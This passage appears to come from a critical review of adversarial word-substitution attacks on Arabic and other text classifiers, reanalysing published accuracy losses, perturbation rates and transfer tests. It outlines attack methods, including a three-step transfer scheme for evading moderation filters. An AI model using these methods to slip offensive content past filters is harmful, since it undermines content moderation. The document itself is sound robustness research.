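Alajmi and colleagues used no human raters for their masked-model attack on tweets, so the evidence on meaning comes from automatic scores. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.25 for XLM-T to 0.38 for AraBERT. The perturbation rate was 64% for CAMeLBERT-Mix, 69% for mBERT, 81% for MARBERT and 82% for XLM-T.

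Their printed example suggests a much lighter edit. In "the friend is the one who consoles you in times of distress", it replaces *al-ṣadīq* "the friend" with *al-rafīq* "the companion", and *al-ḍīq* "distress" with *al-shidda* "hardship". Both are good substitutes. These changes take five character edits, and the original has 29 characters including spaces, so the perturbation rate is about 17%. A rate of 81% would require about 23 edits in a sentence of that length, which means replacing nearly every word.

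Alajmi and colleagues also report a second similarity score, computed from the angle θ between the two vectors:

sim = 1 − θ / π

This score makes the texts look closer than the cosine does. A cosine of 0.25 becomes 0.58, but vectors at right angles, with a cosine of 0, already score 0.50.

The low cosines are weaker evidence of lost meaning than they seem. Another attack in the same study only exchanges letters to imitate dialect spelling. Most words stay recognisable to a reader, yet the cosines were also about 0.3 for four of the five models. The program that computed the vectors may therefore be highly sensitive to any unfamiliar word form, even when the meaning is unchanged. Alajmi and colleagues also describe the attack on conjunctions inconsistently, first writing that it kept cosine similarity above 90% and then concluding that it caused the largest drop in similarity scores.

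The paper states that its attacks produced texts that were grammatically correct and similar in meaning to the originals, but the perturbation rates make this doubtful for the masked-model attack. It is unknown whether a reader would have given the changed texts the same labels as the originals.

### Grammatical errors that change the prediction

A substitution can fool a classifier because of a grammatical error it introduces rather than the new word itself. Alshemali and Kalita's 2019 attack broke the agreement between adjectives and nouns without replacing any words. It reduced sentiment analysis accuracy by an average of 52.97% for a bidirectional LSTM and 50.44% for a convolutional network.

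In the hotel review, such an attack might change *naẓīfa* to the masculine *naẓīf*. A reader would notice the mistake but still understand that the room is clean. Both of their networks worked on whole words, so a changed ending could produce a form that was rare or absent in the training data. Transformers may still recognise the stem among a word's pieces, so the change could affect AraBERT or MARBERT less.

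The result matters for substitution attacks because their filters let agreement errors through. If an attacker replaces *naẓīfa* with a masculine synonym and the label changes, either the synonym or the wrong gender could be the cause. Testing the synonym with the correct feminine ending, and the original adjective with the masculine ending, would help to show which. If the original adjective with the wrong ending also changed the label, the gender error alone would be enough to change it. Neither Alshahrani and colleagues nor Alajmi and colleagues describe such a comparison.

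Raising a similarity threshold might not remove these errors. Chiang and Lee tested how well the cosine between TextFooler's word vectors separates true synonyms from other replacements in English. On their measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Synonyms in the right sense compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.980 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
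| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The last score is below chance because forms of the same word tend to have closer vectors than synonyms. A stricter threshold therefore favours changes such as "recommend" to "recommends". Chiang and Lee found that Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler often made ungrammatical changes of this kind, and they expect the same filters to fail in other languages. The risk could be greater in Arabic, where a word has many more forms than in English.

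### What readers made of English attacks

Two larger studies of English text covered some of the same attacks but measured different things. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 people original and altered reviews of films and businesses and asked whether each review was positive or negative. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers short passages from news texts and business reviews with one changed word highlighted. The workers rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning.

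The table includes two attacks not described so far. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, and BAE takes candidates from a masked language model.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Readers gave the correct label | Average rating for meaning (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word vectors | 85.9% | 3.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 2.70 |
| BERT-ATTACK | masked language model | 71.1% | 2.55 |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 1.85 |
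| Original texts | – | 88.8% | – |

Hauser and colleagues used their ratings to estimate how many successful attacks were valid. They counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree", and an attack as valid only if all its replacements were. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the estimate is

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

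For TextFooler, q was 0.24, so an attack that changes one word would have a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three words would have a 1.4% chance. The overall estimates were that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, compared with under 2% of BERT-ATTACK's and about 1% of BAE's. The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is not true.

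TextFooler therefore nearly passes the label standard, although it fails the other almost completely. Its 85.9% is not significantly different from the result for the original texts. A poor synonym often leaves a review's overall verdict intact, which is what a sentiment classifier has to predict. The label is the more relevant standard for testing a classifier, and the 4% estimate understates how many of TextFooler's texts reveal real errors.

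The masked-model attacks did badly by both standards. BAE's 55.4% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. These attacks are the more relevant comparison for Arabic, because Alshahrani and colleagues and Alajmi and colleagues also took their candidates from a masked language model. BAE did badly even with a required sentence similarity of 0.936, so a strict similarity filter does not guarantee valid texts. The Arabic attacks used other models and filters, so only a test with Arabic readers can show whether their texts did better.

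The success of some attacks also depends on how the program applies a filter. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original, at the same threshold, the success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news texts and from 90% to 49% on business reviews. They also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the vectors of the old and new words in BERT-ATTACK and BAE. On news texts, this cut BERT-ATTACK's success rate from 79% to 21% and BAE's from 14% to 0.3%.

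### The case for automatic filters

In Hauser and colleagues' data, replacements with higher automatic scores for word or sentence similarity were much more likely to satisfy the raters. They argue that the stricter thresholds of Morris and colleagues throw out many changes that people accept. By this argument, the fall in TextFooler's success rate under those thresholds exaggerates BERT's robustness. Chiang and Lee are more sceptical of sentence scores, since opposites scored about as high as synonyms in their tests. Both can be right, because similarity scores can be a useful guide on average and still be wrong about many individual texts.

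*Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) defends attacks more directly. Annotators gave most of its altered texts the original label. Adding the texts to the training data changed accuracy on ordinary texts by only −0.4 to +0.8 points. The researchers take this as evidence that most labels were still correct, since wrong labels should have harmed the model. But Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's output also had little effect on accuracy, even though their raters were unsure whether it preserved meaning. The training test therefore seems too insensitive to replace human judgement.

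Readers also differ in how easily they notice a substitution. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered, while *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, found synonym substitutions hard to detect even for readers who knew to look for them. A substitution that is hard to notice can still change which label is correct. In the printed hotel review, "excellent" reads as naturally as "good" but justifies a different rating.

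Some researchers combine automatic filters with human checks. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan, cites AdvGLUE, an English benchmark for which about 90% of the generated texts either changed the meaning or divided the annotators. It proposes screening texts automatically, then keeping only those that every annotator scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for acceptability.

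*TaeBench* (2024), a benchmark of toxic texts altered to evade detection, trained two filters on human judgements, one for whether a text was still toxic and one for whether a person could plausibly have written it. Three annotators made each judgement, and another person settled disagreements. People also checked 200 texts from each filtering step. Under the guidelines, informal internet language counted as natural even where it broke the rules of school grammar. A similar rule would let Arabic speakers judge dialect posts without holding them to MSA grammar.

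## How much accuracy Arabic models lose

Alshahrani et al. and Alajmi et al. both replaced words with AraBERT's suggestions and measured the effect on Arabic classifiers. The reported accuracy losses for transformers range from 13 to 44 points, but the two studies use "accuracy" and "success rate" in different senses, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### What each study counts

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly. An attack then changes its labels on 40 reviews, 36 that it had labeled correctly and 4 that it had labeled incorrectly. Two of those 4 are now labeled correctly. This result gives four different figures.

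| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After-attack accuracy on all texts | (80 − 36 + 2) / 100 | 46% |
| After-attack accuracy as Laatyaoui and Saber count it | (80 − 36) / 100 | 44% |
| Success rate as Alshahrani and colleagues count it | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Success rate as Alajmi and colleagues count it | 36 / 80 | 45% |

Laatyaoui and Saber attack only the texts that the model first classified correctly, because an accidental change from wrong to right would hide some of the damage. Their model classified 74.08% of the texts correctly before the attack. Altering one letter lowered its accuracy by 2.24 points, so the attack fooled it on about 3% of the texts it had classified correctly.

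Alshahrani and colleagues keep the misclassified texts in their sample, arguing that removing them would turn a black-box attack into a white-box one. But finding these texts requires only the dataset's labels and the model's predictions, not access to its weights. Alajmi and colleagues exclude such texts from their success rate and still describe their attacks as black-box.

### Hotel reviews and dialect posts

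Alshahrani and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned AraBERT version 2, which they call BERT, and two smaller networks, WordCNN and WordLSTM, which they trained from scratch. They measured ordinary test accuracy on a tenth of each dataset and then attacked 1,000 texts from each.

| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy | Score before attack | Score after attack | Drop in points | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
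| HARD (hotel reviews) | WordCNN | 75% | 32.09% | 32.05% | 0.04 | 50% |
| HARD | WordLSTM | 80% | 34.82% | 33.90% | 0.92 | 51% |
| HARD | BERT | 83% | 88.59% | 73.90% | 14.69 | 51% |
| MSDA (dialect posts) | WordCNN | 77% | 45.15% | 39.31% | 5.84 | 30% |
| MSDA | WordLSTM | 83% | 47.48% | 41.73% | 5.75 | 25% |
| MSDA | BERT | 86% | 90.55% | 63.62% | 26.93 | 26% |

The two score columns, which the paper labels "accuracy", are averages of the probabilities the model gives to its answers, so they measure confidence. A model with four labels can give its answer a probability of only 32% and still be right, as long as each of the other three gets less. WordCNN can therefore start at 32% on the hotel reviews even though it classifies 75% of the test reviews correctly.

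Alshahrani and colleagues chose this measure because a black-box attacker should not know the model's test accuracy, but researchers can use that figure to evaluate the attack without giving it to the attacker. Alshahrani and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two kinds of "accuracy" may come from the number of texts, the preprocessing and the models' existing errors. The number of texts can't explain a gap of 43 points, because accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 texts would normally be within about 3 points of the test accuracy.

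The paper doesn't specify which label's probability goes into the average after an attack. The figures give some clues. Suppose it is the original label's. Once another label has overtaken it, the original can have at most 50%. BERT changed its answer on 51% of the hotel reviews, so the average could be no higher than

0.51 × 50% + 0.49 × 100% = 74.5%

The reported 73.90% is just below this limit. To reach that score, BERT would have to assign a probability of nearly 100% to its answer on every review where the answer stayed the same. More likely, the average uses the probability of whichever label the model ranks highest after the attack. Then a review that goes from Excellent at 90% to Good at 85% counts as a loss of only 5 points, even though the model's answer has changed. This would also explain how WordCNN changed half its answers on the hotel reviews while its score fell by 0.04 points.

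On the dialect posts, BERT's score fell by 26.93 points, but only 26% of its answers changed. The posts with changed answers could account for at most 26 points of the drop, even if BERT's score on each had fallen from 100% to zero. BERT must also have lost confidence on posts where it kept its answer, so the attack probably left replacements in the text even when it failed to change the answer.

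### Whether BERT is more fragile than the smaller networks

The attack changed almost the same share of labels for BERT, WordCNN and WordLSTM on the hotel reviews, and on the dialect posts it changed WordCNN's labels most often. These shares don't support Alshahrani and colleagues' conclusion that BERT models are more susceptible to the attack than the other two.

The conclusion therefore depends on the scores, which had much less room to fall for the smaller networks. If the average uses the preferred label's probability, it can't fall below 25% on the hotel reviews, which have four labels, or below 33.3% on the dialect posts, which have three. On the hotel reviews, WordCNN could then lose at most 7 points and BERT at most 64. The table gives each drop as a share of the largest possible drop.

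| Model | HARD | MSDA |
|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 1% | 49% |
| WordLSTM | 9% | 41% |
| BERT | 23% | 47% |

On this measure, BERT lost more confidence than the other models on the hotel reviews but about as much as WordCNN on the dialect posts. The results do not establish that BERT is more fragile in general.

In their literature review, Alajmi and colleagues cite the drop of 26.93 as a fall in AraBERT's accuracy. The number measures confidence, which readers cannot tell from the review.

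### What the true accuracy could have been

The success rate and the test accuracy together set limits on BERT's real after-attack accuracy. Let *a* be the accuracy before the attack and *s* the share of answers that changed. The after-attack accuracy A then satisfies

a − s ≤ A ≤ a − s + 2 · min(s, 1 − a)

For the hotel reviews, *a* is 83% and *s* is 51%. In the worst case, all the changed answers had been right, which leaves an accuracy of 83 − 51 = 32%. In the best case, the attack corrected every wrong answer (17% of the total), and the other changes (34% of the total) made right answers wrong. Accuracy is then 83 − 34 + 17 = 66%.

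For the dialect posts, the same calculation gives a range of 60% to 88%. The upper limit is above the original accuracy of 86%, so the published figures don't prove that accuracy fell, although it almost certainly did.

If right and wrong answers were equally likely to change, and a changed wrong answer was equally likely to become any other label, BERT's accuracy would fall by roughly 39 points to 44% on the hotel reviews and by 21 points to 65% on the dialect posts. The scores, however, drop more on the dialect posts. Alshahrani and colleagues infer from them that the attack produces fewer adversarial examples from dialect posts but that those are "more potent". Counting correct answers might show that the attack does more damage on the hotel reviews.

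These limits assume that BERT was as accurate on the 1,000 texts as on the test set. The paper describes drawing the texts from each dataset but doesn't mention limiting them to the test set, so some may have been training texts, on which a model usually does better. If BERT had started at 95% accuracy on the hotel reviews, for example, the range would narrow to between 44% and 54%.

The number of labels also affects the success rate. In the original HARD dataset, ratings of 1 and 2 are negative and ratings of 4 and 5 are positive. Alshahrani and colleagues used the four ratings as separate labels, which they renamed Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent. In both hotel examples they print, the attack moves the answer between Good and Excellent, which would not count as a success against a classifier that only separates positive from negative. This may partly explain why the attack changed twice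 as many answers on the hotel reviews as on the dialect posts.

### Tweets with AraBERT's substitutes

Alajmi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on about 14,700 tweets labelled positive or negative and tested them on about 1,080 others. They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost in the two word-substitution attacks. "Text changed" is the perturbation rate, measured by edit distance.

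| Model | Accuracy before | Loss from masked-model attack | Text changed | Loss from conjunction attack | Text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 13 points | 20% | 58 points | 29% |
| CAMeLBERT-Mix | 95% | 24.3 points | 64% | 21.5 points | 24% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 39 points | 81% | 1.5 points | 25% |
| mBERT | 87% | 39.2 points | 69% | 4 points | 26% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 44 points | 82% | 39 points | 53% |

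After the masked-model attack, XLM-T classified 50% of the tweets correctly and mBERT 47.8%, about the same as guessing between two labels. MARBERT and mBERT lost almost the same number of percentage points, but mBERT was less accurate before the attack. Assuming the texts they had already misclassified stayed misclassified, the attack turned 39% of MARBERT's correct answers and 45% of mBERT's into wrong ones.

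Small differences between the models may be due to chance. Alajmi and colleagues altered a subset of their data but do not give its size. When they repeated two of the character-level attacks on retrained models, they reported ten accuracies to two decimal places, and all ten match a whole number of texts out of 115. For example, 26 out of 115 is 22.61%. Those two tests therefore probably used 115 texts or a multiple of 115. The word-level figures show no such pattern, but if they came from samples of about the same size, an accuracy of 60% would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The gap between MARBERT and XLM-T could then be due to chance, but the gap between AraBERT and XLM-T would still be much too large for that.

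### Why AraBERT lost the least

Alajmi and colleagues conclude that AraBERT is less vulnerable to substitution by similar words than the other models. But they also used AraBERT to generate the substitutes, which may have reduced the attack's effect on it. A classifier fine-tuned from AraBERT starts with the same word vectors and treats mostly the same words as interchangeable, so these substitutes may change its predictions less than they change another model's.

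A model can still be vulnerable when the substitute words come from a related model. In English, BERT-ATTACK used BERT to attack BERT and left it with about 5% accuracy on business reviews. Alshahrani and colleagues took candidates from one version of AraBERT, attacked another, and changed half its answers on the hotel reviews. Both attacks tested many candidates for each word on the victim model. Alajmi and colleagues do not say how many candidates they tried. If their attack took only AraBERT's first suggestion, the shared origin of the two models would matter more, because the attack would never try the less likely words that might fool the victim.

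A simpler explanation is that the attack changed only 20% of the text when AraBERT was the victim, compared with 64% to 82% for the other models. For each 1% of text changed, AraBERT lost the most accuracy on average, at 0.65 points, followed by mBERT (0.57), XLM-T (0.54), MARBERT (0.48) and CAMeLBERT-Mix (0.38). This measure is crude because the first few replacements probably do more damage than later ones, which would make the models whose texts changed most look more robust.

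It is unclear why the attack changed so much less text for AraBERT. AraBERT may have divided words into the same pieces as the model that supplied the substitutes, so that each substitution changed only the piece it replaced. With the other models, replacing one piece of a word might have altered the whole word or its neighbours.

Two further tests could settle the question. One would repeat the attack with MARBERT supplying the substitutes, to show whether MARBERT then lost the least accuracy. The other would limit the attack to the same number of replaced words for every model.

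### Replacing only conjunctions

The conjunction attack almost reversed the ranking. AraBERT lost the most accuracy, and MARBERT, which had lost 39 points to the masked-model attack, lost almost none. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that AraBERT and XLM-T depend on conjunctions to follow how the parts of a sentence relate.

Their printed example does not fit that explanation well. It replaces من (*man*, "who") with اللذي, intended as *alladhī*, which also means "who". Both are relative pronouns rather than conjunctions, and they have the same function here, so the sentence structure hardly changes.

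The replacement is also a misspelling of الذي, which is written with one *l*. The mistake is easy to make because related forms, such as the dual اللذان (*alladhāni*), have two. The attack may therefore expose a weakness in handling misspelled words rather than synonyms.

Other results in the study partly support this. When the attackers replaced letters with similar-looking ones, AraBERT's accuracy fell from 94% to zero, while MARBERT's fell by 13 points. MARBERT was trained on a billion tweets, which probably contain many misspellings, whereas AraBERT was trained mostly on edited news and Wikipedia. But the other models don't follow this pattern. mBERT's Arabic training text also came from Wikipedia, yet the model lost only 4 points to the conjunction attack, while XLM-T, which was trained on tweets, lost 39.

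XLM-T's result may have another cause, since the attack changed 53% of its text, about twice as much as for any other model. In the printed example, the replacement takes five character edits in a 29-character sentence, or 17%. Reaching 53% would take three such replacements, and few sentences of that length contain three conjunctions, so the attack may have replaced other words too. Rerunning the attack with *alladhī* spelled correctly, and listing the words it replaced, would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from spelling.

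Alajmi and colleagues also inserted vowel marks without changing any letters, which lowered AraBERT's accuracy by 92 points but MARBERT's by only 5. Paraphrasing whole sentences lowered the five models' accuracy by between 59 and 85 points, a larger drop than either word-level attack caused in any of them.

### Spam and offensive language

Anwar Alajmi had earlier tried the same kinds of attack on a spam classifier with an accuracy of 99.4%. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Arabic Spam Classifiers* reports that two word-level attacks guided by SHAP values reduced accuracy by 23% on average. The two attacks may have differed greatly in their effect, as they did for most of the models on tweets. Vowel marks reduced accuracy by up to 95% and paraphrasing by 77.4%. Two attacks that combined changes at several levels reduced accuracy to 8.3% and 0.9%.

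The main evidence on offensive language comes from Moroccan Arabic. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Building Robust Offensive Language Detection*, Ouali, Raisi and colleagues (2026) replaced the two most important words in each post with synonyms from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They kept the texts that fooled DarijaBERT, an encoder for Moroccan Arabic, and tested four fine-tuned large language models on them. They measured performance by F-measure (F1), which ranges from 0 to 1.

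| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Recall before | Recall after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-Chat | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 20.7% |
| ArabianGPT | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 18.0% |
| Falcon Arabic | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 15.8% |

The attack mainly reduced recall in three of the models. GPT-4o mini missed about 12% of the offensive posts before the attack and 35% after it. A moderation system with that weakness would let through many more offensive posts without flagging many more harmless ones.

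The success rates are harder to interpret. Ouali and colleagues report a success rate of 11.6% for adding a neutral sentence to each post, even though GPT-4o mini's F1 stayed at 0.88. That figure must include more than a net loss of correct answers, such as posts the model already had wrong or changes from wrong to right. The 15.8% success rate for synonyms is not much higher than the rate for the neutral sentence.

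Some of the substitutions also change which label is correct. In the study's example, the attack replaces a verb that describes wrongdoing coming back on someone with one that means "humiliate". DarijaBERT's label changes from not offensive to offensive, and a reader might well agree that the altered text is offensive.

An earlier study of the same task, by Abdellaoui and colleagues in 2024, also tried attacks on letters and words. Ouali and colleagues cite its success rates only for edits to letters or spaces, which range from 13% for repeated vowels to 29% for dots between letters. Laatyaoui and Saber mention a 2024 attack on offensive-language classifiers that fooled AraBERT and QARiB, another Arabic encoder, but give no figures.

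*Adversarially Robust Multitask Learning for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection in Arabic* (Alshahrani and Aksoy, 2025) reports attacks on a classifier built on MARBERT version 2. The attacks lowered its macro-F1 for hate speech (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) from 88% to 74%. They altered letters and sentences but did not substitute words, so the drop does not measure how the classifier would handle synonyms.

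### Which losses can be compared

The table lists the results for word substitution. It includes the accuracy losses of the small networks in *Towards a robust deep learning framework for Arabic sentiment analysis* but leaves out the experiment by Alshalan and Rekabdar because published accounts of its results disagree.

| Source | Model | Dataset | Attack | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
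| Alshahrani and colleagues | AraBERT version 2 | HARD, four labels | masked model | mean prediction score | 14.7 points |
| Alshahrani and colleagues | AraBERT version 2 | MSDA, three labels | masked model | mean prediction score | 26.9 points |
| Alajmi and colleagues | five encoders | tweets, two labels | masked model | accuracy | 13 to 44 points |
| Alajmi and colleagues | five encoders | tweets, two labels | conjunctions | accuracy | 1.5 to 58 points |
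| Al-Ajmi | spam classifier | not named in the abstract | two word-level attacks | accuracy, in points or as a share | 23% on average |
| Ouali and colleagues | four large language models | Moroccan posts, two labels | synonyms chosen against DarijaBERT | F1 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| *Towards a robust deep learning framework for Arabic sentiment analysis* | seven small networks | book reviews, two labels | neighbouring word vectors | accuracy | 11.5 to 34.4 points |

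The safest comparisons are within the rows from Alajmi and colleagues, because all five models were tested on the same task with the same measure, though the attack changed more text for some models than for others. The spam result is the closest match from another study. It comes from the same line of research, and the classifier's accuracy began near 100%, so its loss in percentage points is almost the same as its loss as a share of the original accuracy. The average loss on tweets, across both attacks and all five models, is 28 points, close to the 23% loss on spam.

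The losses in the two masked-model studies aren't comparable, because one study measures lost confidence and the other measures lost accuracy. The share of answers changed by the attack is a better basis for comparison. For AraBERT, that share was 51% on hotel reviews and 26% on dialect posts. On tweets, its accuracy fell 13 points, which implies that the attack changed about 14% of its correct answers. But the tweets had only two labels, which makes an answer harder to change, and the two attacks searched for replacements differently, so the gap between 14% and 51% isn't evidence that one version of AraBERT is more robust than another.

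## Whether the results carry over to other models and other languages

Most of the attacks described so far send the victim model many queries and need a probability with each answer. A website that filters offensive posts usually shows an attacker only whether a post was published or rejected, and it can block an account that submits a hundred versions of the same sentence.

An attacker who can't query the target can attack a substitute instead:

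1. Train a classifier for the same task on public data. Researchers call this the source model.
2. Attack the source model, with as many queries as necessary.
3. Submit the finished texts to the real target.

This works only if the texts transfer, meaning that changes chosen to fool one model also fool another. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites a 2021 study that compromised an online service built on BERT and generated highly transferable texts.

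In English, attacks often transfer only partially from one model to another. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports an attack that left BERT with 0% accuracy on business reviews, while an LSTM still classified 52.5% of the same altered reviews correctly. Li and colleagues found that their altered texts transferred less well in text classification than in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

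*Elephant in the Room* (2020) suggests a reason. Of the three attacks it compares, TextFooler was the best at fooling the source model, but its texts were the least effective against BERT. TextFooler replaces as few words as possible and stops once the label changes. In the hotel review, it might stop when the source model gives Good a probability of 0.46 and Excellent 0.45. Another model that weighs the words slightly differently could still choose Excellent. An attacker who wants texts to transfer could continue until the source model is confidently wrong, but this would change more words.

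### The Arabic transfer test

Alshahrani and colleagues tested transfer between the three classifiers they had attacked (BERT in the table is AraBERT). For each dataset, they took 245 altered texts and their originals, and had each model classify texts made against the other two. They measured transfer as the drop in accuracy from the originals to the altered texts.

| Dataset | Victim | Source | Originals | Altered texts | Difference |
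|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | WordCNN | WordLSTM | 52.65% | 47.34% | 5.31 |
| Hotel reviews | WordCNN | BERT | 65.71% | 34.28% | 31.43 |
| Hotel reviews | WordLSTM | WordCNN | 56.32% | 43.67% | 12.65 |
| Hotel reviews | WordLSTM | BERT | 60.81% | 39.18% | 21.63 |
| Hotel reviews | BERT | WordCNN | 75.51% | 24.48% | 51.03 |
| Hotel reviews | BERT | WordLSTM | 74.28% | 25.71% | 48.57 |
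| Dialect posts | WordCNN | WordLSTM | 87.34% | 12.65% | 74.69 |
| Dialect posts | WordCNN | BERT | 86.53% | 13.46% | 73.07 |
| Dialect posts | WordLSTM | WordCNN | 83.26% | 16.73% | 66.53 |
| Dialect posts | WordLSTM | BERT | 82.04% | 17.95% | 64.09 |
| Dialect posts | BERT | WordCNN | 89.38% | 10.61% | 78.77 |
| Dialect posts | BERT | WordLSTM | 88.16% | 11.83% | 76.33 |

The differences are largest when BERT is the target. Alshahrani and colleagues conclude that BERT is the most vulnerable to transferred attacks, and that models trained on dialect are more vulnerable than those trained on MSA.

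However, the two accuracies in every row add up to 99.99%. In the first row, 52.65% and 47.34% of 245 texts correspond to 129 and 116 texts, which add up to 245. All 24 accuracies match whole numbers of texts in this way, with the extra decimals cut off instead of rounded, which accounts for the missing 0.01 percentage points.

In all twelve rows, the accuracy on the original texts and the accuracy on the altered texts add up to 100%, which can't be a coincidence. Two separate measurements could add up to anything from 0% to 200%, because a model can classify both versions of a text correctly or get both wrong. Each row therefore contains only one independent number. If *a* is the accuracy on the originals, the accuracy on the altered texts is 100 − *a* and the difference is 2*a* − 100. Alshahrani and colleagues do not mention or explain the pattern.

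What the test shows depends on which column was measured. If it was the column for the original texts, the other column may just be the share of those texts that the model got wrong, in which case the table contains no information about transfer. A model that does well on ordinary texts would then automatically get a high transfer score. This could explain BERT's position, since it has the highest test accuracy on both datasets.

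If they measured the altered texts, their conclusion about BERT is better supported. Each model's ordinary test accuracy can roughly replace the missing accuracy on the original texts. By that estimate, BERT loses 57 to 59 points on hotel reviews, compared with 28 to 41 for the other two models, and 74 to 75 points on dialect posts, compared with 64 to 66. But the attack would then have to transfer unusually well. The changes were chosen to fool a different model, yet these models would have classified only 11% to 18% of the dialect posts correctly, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

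A third possibility is that the program compared the two versions of each text and counted how often each one scored higher. In that case, the figures would not be accuracies. Alshahrani and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so other researchers could settle the question by listing the model's predictions for both versions of every text.

Even with reliable figures, the test would cover only part of the problem. The source and victim models were trained on the same dataset, which a real attacker might not have. AraBERT was also the only transformer, so the test can't show whether texts made to fool AraBERT would also fool MARBERT. Alajmi and colleagues tested five transformers but generated separate word-level texts for each one. Only their paraphrases were the same for all five.

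### Ukrainian, another richly inflected language

*Precision vs. Perturbation* (Mudryi and Ignatenko, 2025) adapted TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK to Ukrainian. Like Arabic, Ukrainian has many inflected forms and lacks some of the English resources that these attacks use. The paper tested the attacks on three types of text: product and travel reviews rated from 1 to 5, news headlines on five topics, and Telegram posts labelled manipulative or not.

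For TextFooler, they first considered ordinary word vectors, but the 15 nearest neighbours of the word for "good" included "not good" and "bad". They used a synonym dictionary of 15,000 entries instead. They removed duplicates and words that differed only in grammatical form, used a second dictionary to remove antonyms, added some synonyms by hand and reviewed part of the result. The median word had 16 synonyms. The program pymorphy2 then put each synonym into the same grammatical form as the word it replaced. They don't describe adjusting neighbouring words, which may be necessary when the new noun has a different gender.

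The Ukrainian version of BERT-ATTACK took candidates from a large version of XLM-R. It accepted only whole words and dropped the step that combines word fragments, because the combinations were rarely valid in Ukrainian. It also discarded candidates whose word vectors were too far from the original word's.

Replacing one word in each text with a synonym, chosen to do the most harm, lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 12.6 points. The full attacks replaced more words and caused larger losses.

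| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before | Points lost, TextFooler | Points lost, BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Ukr-RoBERTa | 76.3% | 40.3 | 13.0 |
| Reviews | XLM-R | 77.9% | 28.2 | 10.6 |
| Reviews | SBERT | 77.6% | 27.9 | 12.8 |
| Headlines | Ukr-RoBERTa | 98.8% | 15.4 or 25.7 | 19.9 |
| Headlines | XLM-R | 93.5% | 10.6 | 24.4 |
| Headlines | SBERT | 93.5% | 10.8 | 27.0 |
| Telegram posts | Ukr-RoBERTa | 81.4% | 33.8 | 23.0 |
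| Telegram posts | XLM-R | 80.1% | 32.7 | 18.6 |
| Telegram posts | SBERT | 81.7% | 36.6 | 24.6 |

One cell has two values because Mudryi and Ignatenko report two starting accuracies for Ukr-RoBERTa on headlines, 88.55% in their TextFooler results and 98.83% in their other tables.

The Ukrainian losses are similar to the 13 to 44 points that Arabic encoders lost on tweets when AraBERT supplied the replacements. The Ukrainian attacks needed fewer changes, replacing 4% to 20% of the words on average. The Arabic attacks changed 20% to 82% of the text, measured in characters.

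The Ukrainian results do not settle whether AraBERT lost the least accuracy in that test because a related model supplied the substitutes. XLM-R had the smallest average loss when a larger XLM-R supplied the substitutes, which seems to support that explanation. But it also had the smallest when they came from the dictionary, so it may have been the most robust of the three models.

### How many Ukrainian replacements were valid

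Mudryi and Ignatenko checked 100 replacements for each combination of attack and dataset. They counted a replacement as good if it kept both the grammatical form and the meaning. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| Attack | Good | Wrong meaning | Wrong grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single synonym | 23–40% | 48–68% | 8–12% |
| TextFooler | 38–51% | 40–57% | 5–9% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 36–42% | 54–61% | 0–6% |

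Few replacements had grammatical errors, so the program that inflected the synonyms evidently worked. Choosing words with the right meaning was much harder. The dictionary turned "Formula 1 teams" into "Formula 1 commands", because the Ukrainian word for "team" can also mean an order. The masked language model changed "very nice cookie" to "very nice milk". An Arabic attack could still make both kinds of mistake even if it inflected every word correctly.

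Mudryi and Ignatenko conclude that BERT-ATTACK produced the best replacements overall. Their figures support this for grammar, but TextFooler had a larger share of good replacements on reviews and headlines.

A headline is also more likely to contain a bad replacement when an attack changes several words. TextFooler replaced about two words in an average headline, and 38% of its replacements there were good. If the replacements were independent, both would be good in only about 14% of headlines with two. The original label would still be correct for many of the others, since "commands" doesn't stop a headline from being about sport, but classifier errors can't account for all of the lost accuracy.

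### Indian languages and the supply of synonyms

A comparison of Indian languages suggests that the size of a synonym resource can strongly affect how robust a model appears. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) mainly studies changes to letters, but it also reports a synonym attack on IndicBERTv2, an encoder for Indian languages. The attack took its replacements from IndoWordNet, a group of linked wordnets.

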